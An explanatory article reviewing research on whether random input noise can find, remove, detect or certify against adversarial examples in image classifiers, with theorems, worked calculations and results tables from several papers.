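# Can random noise detect, prevent or certify against adversarial examples?

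## What are adversarial examples, and what is noise supposed to do about them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, a network might label an altered photograph of a cat as an aeroplane, even though a person still sees a cat. The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 spammers were already getting past linear spam filters by adding harmless words to their messages. Research on the problem grew into a large field after Christian Szegedy and others showed in 2014 that deep image networks fail in a similar way.

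Adding random noise to the input is one of the simplest responses to adversarial examples. It takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Researchers have used it to look for weak spots, remove them through training, detect attacked inputs, and prove that an input has no weak spot within some distance.

### Inputs, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are brightness values between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so the image is a point in n-dimensional space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so n = 3,072. ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, has images of various sizes, but many networks take them at 224 by 224 pixels, so n =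 150,528.

The classifier divides this space into regions, and the surface where its answer changes is the decision boundary. An attacker looks for a small change that moves the input across this boundary.

Two measures of a perturbation's length are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat. The attack has an ℓ2 norm of 1.94 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.19, so no colour value moved by more than about a fifth of its range.

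The difference between the two measures grows with n. A perturbation that shifts every coordinate by 0.03 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 on any image, but its ℓ2 norm is 0.03 × √n, which is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on ImageNet. A result about perturbations of fixed Euclidean length therefore does not apply unchanged to perturbations with a fixed limit per coordinate. Sutton and colleagues give this caution about their own theorems.

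A norm makes the definition exact. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) defines a point y as an ε-adversarial example to x if ‖y − x‖∞ ≤ ε and the classifier gives x and y different answers. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, instead compare the classifier's answer for y with the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if that answer is any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The case of interest here is a classifier that is right about the clean image, so a changed answer is the same as a wrong one.

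### Four jobs for noise

Noise, in this context, is a perturbation drawn at random with no regard to the network. It is often Gaussian, with an independent draw of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate, or else uniform over a ball or cube around the input. People have given it four different jobs:

- Probing a clean input for weakness. A tester adds many random perturbations to an image that nobody has attacked and watches whether the answer ever changes. A single change proves that a weakness exists. No change leaves the matter open.
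- Augmenting the training data. The network sees each training image with fresh noise on it every time, under the original label. The hope is that the decision boundary settles further from the data.
- Exposing or neutralising an attacked input at test time. The operator adds noise to whatever arrives. If the attack relies on a finely tuned pattern, the noise might spoil the pattern and bring back the right answer, or at least make the answer waver enough to give the attack away.
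- Supplying a certificate. The certifier runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and works out from the answers a distance within which no perturbation whatever can change the result.

Evidence about one of these uses of noise does not settle whether another works. Probing tests the existing decision boundary, whereas augmentation moves it, so noise could be useless as a probe and still help in training. Test-time noise is added to the attacked image, which is already on the wrong side of the boundary, so what holds around the clean image may not hold there. Certification, at least in randomised smoothing, applies to a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not to the original network.

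### Two meanings of "stable"

A network's prediction can stay the same under almost every random perturbation of a given size even when an adversarial example of that size exists. This is possible because robustness to random perturbations and robustness to adversarial ones are different properties, both of which Sutton and colleagues define for a classifier with two labels.

The classifier f is ε-stable at x if f(x + s) = f(x) for every perturbation s with ℓ2 norm at most ε. This is worst-case stability. The classifier is ε-stable at x with confidence υ if f(x + s) = f(x) with probability at least υ when s is drawn from a chosen distribution μ over the same ball. This second property depends on μ, and it allows some perturbations to change the output if they are rare under μ.

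Worst-case stability implies stability with confidence, with υ = 1 and for any μ on the ball, but the reverse does not hold. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that an adversarial example for a continuous network is always surrounded by other adversarial examples, so the failing share of the ball is above zero. But it can be far too small for sampling to find. If one perturbation in a million changes the answer, a tester who draws 2,000 of them, as Sutton and colleagues did for each image at each noise level, will see no change in 99.8% of such tests. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a locally flat boundary, the failing share shrinks exponentially as n grows.

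The earlier *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that linear classifiers are √n times as robust to uniform random noise as to adversarial perturbations, where n is the input dimension. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

Trained networks show the same split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network. They measured each network under uniform random noise of radius 0.03 and under a 20-step attack that follows the gradient of the loss:

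| Training | Still correct under random noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On uniform random noise | 99.12% | 0.05% |
| On attacked images | 99.63% | 49.46% |

The noise column counts only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, while the attack column counts all test images. This difference cannot explain why the accuracy of the ordinary and noise-trained networks collapses under attack, because both have clean accuracy above 94%. The three networks would seem nearly equal if judged by the noise column alone.

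Stability with confidence is also called probabilistic robustness, and some researchers pursue it as a goal in its own right. Huang and colleagues argue that perfectly safe regions are usually too small to be informative about ordinary disturbances, because even a drop of rain on a camera lens can push an input outside them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, on the grounds that training against the worst case is overly conservative. This seems right when the disturbance comes from weather or a cheap sensor, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for the unlikely perturbations that it doesn't cover.

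### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves worst-case stability, meaning that for a given input, norm and radius r, no perturbation of size r or less changes the classifier's answer. The largest radius for which this is true is the input's robustness radius. Finding it exactly is very difficult, as Huang and colleagues note, so most methods compute a lower bound instead, called the certified radius.

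A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius. If a perturbation of length 1.9 changes the answer, the radius is below 1.9. If the same image also has a certificate of radius 0.5, its robustness radius lies somewhere between the two figures. So we can't conclude that an input is safe because an attack failed, or that it is vulnerable because an attempt to certify it failed.

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image a frog is stable everywhere but wrong about every image of something else. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

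Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that their proofs involve no randomness. For instance, interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every activation in the network over all allowed perturbations. If the output bounds leave only one possible label, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

Other certificates hold with a stated confidence. Randomised smoothing has to estimate from a finite sample how often each label comes up under noise, and that sample may be unrepresentative. The certifier therefore sets an acceptable error rate beforehand, say one in a thousand, and the probability of issuing a false certificate for a given input is at most that rate.

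A certificate at 99.9% confidence means that no perturbation within the radius is harmful, according to a procedure that has at most one chance in a thousand of being wrong. It does not mean that 99.9% of perturbations are harmless. The uncertainty comes from the certifier's random sample, whereas the υ in stability with confidence is a share of the perturbations themselves. Huang and colleagues' own sampling test involves both kinds of probability. The user sets the error rates for wrongly passing and wrongly failing a network, and the test checks whether the share of harmful perturbations is below a chosen limit. A network can therefore correctly pass even when there are adversarial examples inside the ball.

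### Adversarial training, and the claim against noise

Noise in training is usually compared with adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbations that an attack has chosen to raise its loss (the number that measures how wrong its output is). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate this as minimising, over the network's parameters θ, the average over training pairs (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss, y is the true label and the maximum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. The inner maximisation is the attack. In practice, it takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and brings the result back inside the allowed set after each step, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns.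 Noise augmentation keeps the outer minimisation but replaces the maximum with an average over random δ, which takes much less computation because it requires no search. If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough loss would amount to a guarantee. But Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst perturbation, so the 46% accuracy they measured for their CIFAR-10 network against the strongest attacks they tried is not guaranteed to hold against others.

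Sutton and colleagues conclude that additive noise, whether in training or at test time, is an inefficient way to remove or detect adversarial examples, and that the more demanding adversarial training is needed instead. They also argue that algorithms that use random perturbations to certify robustness may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. Their support for these claims is uneven. They back the claim about probing clean inputs with both theorems and experiments, which use images up to ImageNet size. They tested noise in training on CIFAR-10 alone. For inputs already under attack, they offer only a short remark drawn from the theorems. They tested no certification method, and infer their claim about certification from how many samples it takes to find one misclassification. Enough random draws would eventually find any adversarial region of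 non-zero volume, so the dispute is over how many draws that takes and whether every use of noise has to find such a region.

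## Why does random noise so rarely find an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation works because it points at a nearby part of the decision boundary. Random noise is spread over all n coordinates, so only about 1/√n of its length falls along any one direction fixed in advance. On a CIFAR-10 image, where n = 3,072, noise of length 10 typically moves the image just 0.18 towards or away from the boundary, less than an attack of length 0.5 moves it towards the boundary.

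Sutton and colleagues formalize this picture in a theorem for flat boundaries. In their experiments on trained networks, noise did far worse than an attack, consistent with the theorem, but it still succeeded much more often than a flat boundary would allow.

### A flat boundary at distance ε

Suppose that the boundary near an image x is a plane at distance ε. The shortest adversarial perturbation then has length ε and points straight at the plane. A tester who does not know this direction draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ around x, with δ at least as large as ε. According to Theorem 1 of Sutton and colleagues, the chance that the noisy image lands on the far side of the plane is at most

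½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

In the proof, the plane slices a cap off the ball, and because the noise is uniform, the chance of crossing equals the cap's share of the ball's volume. A smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²), centered at the point of the plane nearest to x, has half its volume beyond the plane. The cap fits inside that half because a point of the cap at depth u beyond the plane and sideways distance w satisfies (ε + u)² + w² ≤ δ², so u² + w² ≤ δ² − ε² − 2εu ≤ δ² − ε². Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so the chance of crossing is at most the half-ball's share of the large ball's volume, ½(√(δ² − ε²)/δ)ⁿ.

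The nth power makes the bound tiny in high dimensions. When the noise is five times as long as the attack (δ = 5ε), the smaller ball has 98% of the larger one's radius. The bound is then 47% in three dimensions, which rules out very little, but about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ in 3,072 dimensions. At δ = 10ε, the bound in 3,072 dimensions is about 10⁻⁷, so a tester would need at least ten million draws on average to see one crossing.

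The theorem requires only the flat boundary and the distance ε, so it applies regardless of where the images come from or how the classifier was trained.

### Why Gaussian noise seems to escape the theorem

If each coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the component of the noise toward the plane is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The noisy image crosses the plane when this component exceeds ε, which happens with probability Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability does not depend on the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, it is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, so a crossing takes about 44 draws on average.

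This is consistent with Theorem 1, which gives exponential decay only if the total length δ of the noise stays fixed as n grows. Gaussian noise has a total length of about σ√n, so with σ fixed it gets longer as the images get larger. The table shows both cases for a boundary at distance 0.5.

| n | Noise from a ball of radius 5: chance of crossing, at most | Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25: chance of crossing | Typical length of that Gaussian noise |
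|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10⁻⁷ | 2.3% | 13.9 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 10⁻³²⁹ | 2.3% | 97 |

Each formula can also reproduce the other's behaviour. If σ is fixed and δ = σ√n, the bound in Theorem 1 approaches ½e^(−ε²/2σ²) for large n, which does not depend on the dimension. If δ is fixed and σ = δ/√n, the Gaussian formula becomes Φ(−√n ε/δ), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

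Sutton and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on drawing noise from a ball, since Gaussian noise and noise from a cube also concentrate near a typical length. They mention only in brackets that this length grows with √n, but the point deserves more weight because the length of the noise matters far more than its shape. People who add noise to images usually set its size per pixel (σ). The number of draws needed to cross a flat boundary then depends on ε/σ, and it is exponential in n only if ε grows in proportion to √n.

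In this example, longer noise, with σ = 0.25, does find an error on a CIFAR-10 image, but at a distance of about 13.9, which is 28 times as far away as the nearest error.

The same formula gives the noise length needed for a given number of draws. With 2,000 draws, the chance of at least one crossing reaches one half when the noise length δ is about √n/3.4 times the attack's length ε, or 16 times on CIFAR-10 and 114 times on ImageNet. The √n is the factor from the 2015 analysis of linear classifiers, and the division by 3.4 comes from making 2,000 draws.

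### How a classifier can be accurate and still have a boundary close to everything

Theorem 1 assumes the image is already near the boundary. It doesn't explain why most images would be near it when the classifier rarely makes a mistake.

Sutton and colleagues address this with a model of two classes, each confined to a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane midway between them. For small ε the balls overlap almost entirely, so in two or three dimensions this classifier would barely beat chance. In high dimensions it is nearly perfect, because almost all of a ball's volume lies within a distance of order 1/√n of any given plane through its centre. Once 1/√n is well below ε, nearly every point of a class is therefore about ε from the boundary, on the correct side.

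For example, with uniformly distributed classes, ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the theorems give an accuracy of at least 99.9998%, and at least the same share of points is vulnerable to an attack of length 0.1. Yet a random perturbation from the ball of radius 0.1 causes an error in at most one case in 31,000. Sutton and colleagues also simulated the model with noise up to 50 times as long as ε, and errors still became very rare as n increased.

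In this model, computing one gradient is also enough to find the best attack direction, because the gradient of the loss points along the shortest route to the boundary. In high dimensions, a perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary will do the same to nearly every other point of that class.

These results assume that the data is spread out, with no region of a ball more than A times as dense as under the uniform distribution. A multiplies the error term in the bounds, and real images may not satisfy the assumption for any reasonable A. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how much of the space of possible images a single class occupies by fitting a box around its examples. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had the volume of a cube with sides of about 0.45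 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96, where the full brightness range is 1. A class that fills so little of the space must be extremely dense where it occurs.

The estimates rest on augmented copies of a few hundred original photographs per class, which probably makes the classes look more compact than they are. Even so, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that an earlier proof by Shafahi and others that adversarial examples are inevitable becomes uninformative at such densities, because its lower bound on their probability is negative. The bounds of the two-balls model would also be uninformative if A were that large, so the model is best taken as a demonstration that accuracy, vulnerability and apparent stability can coexist. Theorem 1 does not depend on A, so the objection does not apply to it.

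Assuming a flat boundary is a more serious restriction. Sutton and colleagues extend their bound to uneven boundaries whose height above some reference plane changes by at most L for each unit of sideways distance. The bound keeps its exponential factor only if L is below 1, and that factor helps only if a typical point's distance from the boundary exceeds roughly L times the noise length δ. If the noise is ten times as long as that distance, L has to stay below about 0.1, so the extension covers gentle undulations but not steep folds.

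### When the margin is zero

In a slightly different model, a ball of radius 1 is cut in half through the middle, each half is assigned to one class, and the halves are moved 2ε apart. The classifier is the plane midway between the flat faces, and it makes no errors. Every point is at least ε from this plane, so by Theorem 1, the probability that random noise of any fixed length δ changes a point's classification shrinks exponentially as n grows.

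If the halves are pushed together, so that ε = 0, the classifier still makes no errors on clean points, but noise from a ball of radius 1 now changes the answer one time in four, in every dimension. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the plane matters, and it has the same distribution for the data point as for the noise. Half the time the noise pushes towards the plane, and half of those times the push is larger than the point's distance from it. For noise of any other fixed length, Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a changed answer stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

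They conclude that the margin between the classes hides the weakness. This follows from the same ratio as before. Without a margin, a typical point's distance from the boundary shrinks like 1/√n, so noise of length 1 is always about √n times as long as that distance. A margin stops the distance from shrinking. A margin is still desirable because it forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation. But a network that gains a small margin can go from visibly fragile to apparently stable while remaining easy to attack.

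### Two thousand random tries against one gradient

The experiments compare a weak attack with a large number of random draws. For CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network on each of the 45 pairs of classes. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and normalised it to length 1. They then tried 256 equally spaced distances along this direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5, and recorded the shortest one that changed the network's classification. An image counts as attackable if any of them did. The average recorded distance on test images ranged from 0.35 for cats against dogs to 1.47 for cars against horses.

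They then drew 2,000 random perturbations uniformly from a ball, scaled them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length recorded for the image, and counted the image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed the network's answer. They did the same with images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and 20,480 validation images.

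| Images | Coordinates | Attackable | Flipped at 2 times | Flipped at 5 times | Flipped at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

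The flipped columns are shares of the attackable images. The upper three rows are medians on test images over pairs of classes numbered consecutively in the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means nine of the 45 pairs. Using only these pairs makes noise look somewhat more effective than it was overall. The median at 10 times is 28.98% over all 45 pairs, and individual pairs range from 4.73% (deer against horses) to 58.79% (dogs against trucks).

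On CIFAR-10, a perturbation computed from a single gradient changed the classifier's answer for about nine images in ten. Two thousand random perturbations, each twice as long, changed the answer for about one in 600 of those images.

Even when some noise changed the answer for an image, most draws usually did not. The cat mentioned earlier had an attack of length 1.94, and noise ten times as long, at 19.4, changed the answer in 83 of 2,000 draws. Noise of this size can shift a colour value by 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an aeroplane with an attack of length 0.39, noise ten times as long changed the answer in only 4 of 2,000 draws.

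### Noise succeeded more often than the theorem allows

These results support the claim that random search is a poor way to find adversarial perturbations, but they don't fit the formula in Theorem 1. At ten times the attack's length on CIFAR-10, the theorem allows at most 10⁻⁷ crossings per draw, or 0.0002 in 2,000 draws. Noise should have flipped no more than about 0.02% of the attackable images, but it flipped 40.57%. At five times the length, the bound is 20 orders of magnitude lower still, yet noise flipped 2.57%. On ImageNet, noise at ten times the length should have flipped no images, but it flipped some.

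A possible cause is that the attack overstated the distance to the boundary. The attack follows a straight line in the direction of the gradient at the clean image. This is the shortest route if the boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it, but a trained network may have a closer boundary in another direction. Sutton and colleagues note that the recorded length is therefore an upper bound on ε.

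An overstatement of only 1.6 times the true distance would close the gap for a typical image. Against a flat boundary on CIFAR-10, 2,000 draws have an even chance of success when the noise is 16 times as long as the true distance. With that overstatement, this is the same as 10 times the recorded length.

It would not explain the flips at smaller multiples. Those need larger errors on a minority of images, about 3.3 times for the 2.57% that flipped at five times the length and about 8 times for the 0.17% that flipped at twice the length. On ImageNet, the images that flipped would need an error of about 11 times. An error that large is possible because the search tried distances about 0.02 apart, so an image 0.002 from the boundary would be recorded as 0.02 away even if the direction was perfect.

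The bird-against-cat problem provides direct evidence that some recorded lengths were too long. Noise no longer than the attack flipped 0.26% of attackable test images, which would be impossible if the attack had found the true distance. But these cases are rare and could be due to the spacing of the search, so they are weak evidence about the typical image.

Curvature of the boundary could produce the same excess without any error in the attack. Noise of length δ moves the image almost entirely sideways. If the boundary is a large sphere of radius R and the image starts a distance ε inside it, this sideways movement brings the image closer to the boundary by about δ²/2R. For δ = 10ε and R = 130ε, that is nearly 0.4ε, which leaves only about 0.6ε to cover, the same as if the attack had overstated the distance by 1.6 times. So a boundary could look flat at the scale of the attack and still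 bend enough at ten times that scale to change how often noise crosses it. It would have to bend towards the image, since bending away would make crossings even rarer.

Sutton and colleagues tested neither explanation. Running a stronger attack with many steps on the same images would show how much of the excess disappears once the distances are more accurate. Until someone does this, Theorem 1 soundly explains why noise is inefficient but is a poor guide to how many samples a particular network will need. The same caution applies to their claim about how many samples certification requires.

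### Do larger images make the search harder?

The fall from 40.57% on CIFAR-10 to 2.5% on ImageNet fits the theory, and Sutton and colleagues suggest that the higher dimension may explain it. But the networks, images and number of classes also differ between the two cases. The comparison also doesn't show how the distance ε depends on n, which determines the effect of noise with a fixed strength per pixel.

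In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study untrained convolutional networks that sort inputs into two classes. The networks have random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. For a given input x with d coordinates, they prove that a single gradient step of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d changes the network's answer with probability at least 95%. If most pixel values are well away from zero, ‖x‖ grows like √d, so the step needs roughly the same Euclidean length whatever the size of the image.

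Their proof also supports the flatness assumption by showing that the gradient hardly changes within a ball large enough to contain the adversarial example. At that scale, a network with random weights behaves almost like a linear one, which is the setting of Theorem 1. The proof does not establish this for noise many times longer than the attack, where the CIFAR-10 results depart from the theorem. Training may also bend the boundary in ways that random weights do not.

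Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated the effect of image size in trained networks by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each on pictures of one size, and searched for the smallest successful perturbation with a many-step gradient attack. They measured the mean squared change per coordinate needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest pictures of food, and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures.

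They describe this as adversarial examples becoming easier to construct, which is right if one measures the change per pixel. But the total Euclidean length of the perturbation grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, depending on the dataset, because the number of coordinates rose 39-fold, more than the mean squared change fell. The length still grew much more slowly than √n, which rose 6.25-fold.

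Random search then does worse whichever way the noise is set. If the noise's length is a fixed multiple of the attack's, its chance of crossing a flat boundary decays exponentially with n, as before. If its strength per pixel is fixed, the chance falls because the boundary is now further away. For example, if an image's ε is twice σ at the lowest resolution, crossing a flat boundary would take about 44 draws. At the highest resolution, this would rise to about 200 draws if ε grew by a factor of 1.3, and to about 17 million if it grew by a factor of 2.65, as it did for the food pictures.

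## What do errors under random noise reveal about nearby adversarial examples?

If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability Φ(−ε/σ). A tester who knows σ can therefore measure the error rate and solve for ε, without computing a gradient or knowing which way the boundary lies. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this relationship to make the strongest case for noise. They argue that we should expect a network that makes errors in noise to also make errors very close to clean images, and that no strange property of the decision boundary is needed to explain them.

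### From an error rate to a distance

If noise of standard deviation σ changes a classifier's answer with probability μ, a flat decision boundary lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on ImageNet. A 1% error rate on noisy copies of an ImageNet picture would therefore mean that the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy is.

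The distance to the boundary depends only weakly on the error rate, so a network has to make almost no errors under noise for the boundary to be much farther away. If the network erred on one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the boundary would be at 0.48, only about twice as far away.

### How the predictions compared with attacks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary network, one trained on noise, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The other two were ordinary and noise-trained versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image.

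Most results lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most: its errors were further away than its performance in noise implied. The plots show medians over groups of 50 images, so they support the formula better for typical images than for any particular image. The search also stopped at a distance of 1.

Three individual images give a sense of the scatter. The predictions here come from applying the formula to the reported error rates:

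| Image | σ | Error rate in noise | Predicted distance | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mistaken for a frog | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, another example | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, mistaken for a poodle | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081 for the first image. That would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so either the prediction or their reported error rate is probably wrong. For the panda, an attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at a distance of 0.024. The prediction of 0.25 was only for the poodle label, so it doesn't reliably estimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

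The errors also indicate which direction leads to the boundary. For the second image in the table, Ford and colleagues averaged many noisy copies that the network had misclassified. The average was also misclassified, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image and the individual copies were typically 2.8 away. Averaging cancels most of the movement parallel to the boundary, which differs from copy to copy, and keeps the movement towards the boundary that the copies share.

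In the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, noise caused more errors than a flat boundary allows at the distances their single-gradient attack found. Ford and colleagues used a many-step attack and found distances that roughly fit a flat boundary, which suggests that the single-gradient attack overstated many distances. But the two groups tested different networks, so the boundary's curvature may still explain part of the excess.

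### Between random noise and a full attack

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already connected the two kinds of robustness for curved boundaries. They pick a random direction and measure how far an image must move along it, forwards or backwards, before the answer changes. If the boundary is flat, this distance is about √n/|z| times the length of the shortest attack, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The ratio is therefore usually of the order of √n, as in the 2015 analysis of linear classifiers. The same factor appears in the work of Ford and colleagues, where noise that gives a 1% error rate is √n/2.33 times as long as the distance to the boundary.

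Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can search, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(n/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. An attacker confined to a subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which may still be invisible on ImageNet. Searching even a small random subspace therefore removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against noise.

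They checked this on 1,000 images for each of four networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In subspaces with 1% to 100% of the dimensions, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, later found the same scaling by fixing the Euclidean length of the perturbation and measuring how often PGD succeeded against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The success curves for subspaces of different sizes nearly coincided once they multiplied the permitted length by √(m/n).

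Both experiments support the idea that the boundary is nearly flat, but neither tests it for pure noise. An attacker restricted to one percent of the dimensions can still search a space of about 31 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on ImageNet. For a single random direction, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5n times the distance to the boundary, or about 15,000 times on CIFAR-10. A radius of only 130 times the distance would produce the typical excess that Sutton and colleagues saw. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a boundary that fails it may still behave as predicted.

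*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a condition that allows bumps in the boundary. Near the image, the boundary must stay between two parallel planes, one slightly closer to the image than the boundary's nearest point and the other slightly further away. If the planes are 20% closer and 20% further, a noise-based distance estimate of 0.23 means the true distance is between 0.19 and 0.29. But the boundary must stay between the planes as far out as the noise reaches, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary at a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10.

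### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s that, unlike the arguments so far, assumes nothing about the boundary's shape.

Suppose that a fixed share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors. The inequality shows that the other noisy copies are farthest from the error region when that region is everything on one side of a plane. Any other shape, such as many scattered pockets, puts at least as many noisy copies within a given distance of an error. Similarly, the ordinary isoperimetric inequality shows that a circular field needs the least fence of all fields with the same area.

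Ford and colleagues use a form of the inequality in which the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) when μ is below one half. This is the same formula as for a flat boundary, but here it is an upper limit for every classifier. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The general form of the inequality puts at least 99% of them within 0.47.

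The theorem is about the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, while the flat-boundary formula is about the distance from the clean image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 from a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with σ = 0.1 takes the image past that distance about 1% of the time. The median noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, not the 0.23 that the flat-boundary formula gives.

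A trained network is unlikely to look like this, and the attacks found errors near clean images. But the evidence for those errors is experimental. The theorem proves only that noisy images have errors nearby. Ford and colleagues state this correctly in their conclusion, although their title suggests something broader.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier bound on the average distance to the nearest misclassification in terms of the error rate on clean data, but for a simple synthetic dataset. Such a proof requires a known distribution, and the distribution of real photographs is unknown. Ford and colleagues instead take the noise around one photograph as the distribution, because the mathematical form of that noise is known exactly.

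They then compared the theorem's limit with the distances to the nearest errors PGD could find, starting from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the distances were close to the limit, so the errors could not be much further from the noisy images unless the networks made fewer errors in noise. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, mainly by reducing errors in noise. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter than those plotted.

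### Errors that remain after training on noise

If errors in noise are the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on noise until they disappear. Ford and colleagues found that they don't disappear on new images:

| Images | Noise σ | Accuracy in noise, training images | Accuracy in noise, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
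| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% |

The CIFAR-10 networks classified noisy training images almost perfectly but did less well on noisy test images. Part of the ImageNet shortfall is unrelated to noise, because a network trained on clean images scores only 75.9% on clean test images.

The errors are spread across many images, not just a few difficult ones. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the decision boundary is flat, each of these images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

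The theorem implies that typical noisy images with σ = 0.6 can be more than 5 away from any error only if the network's error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵. Even that would be modest robustness, since a perturbation of length 5 is barely visible on an ImageNet picture.

### Noise as a check on defences

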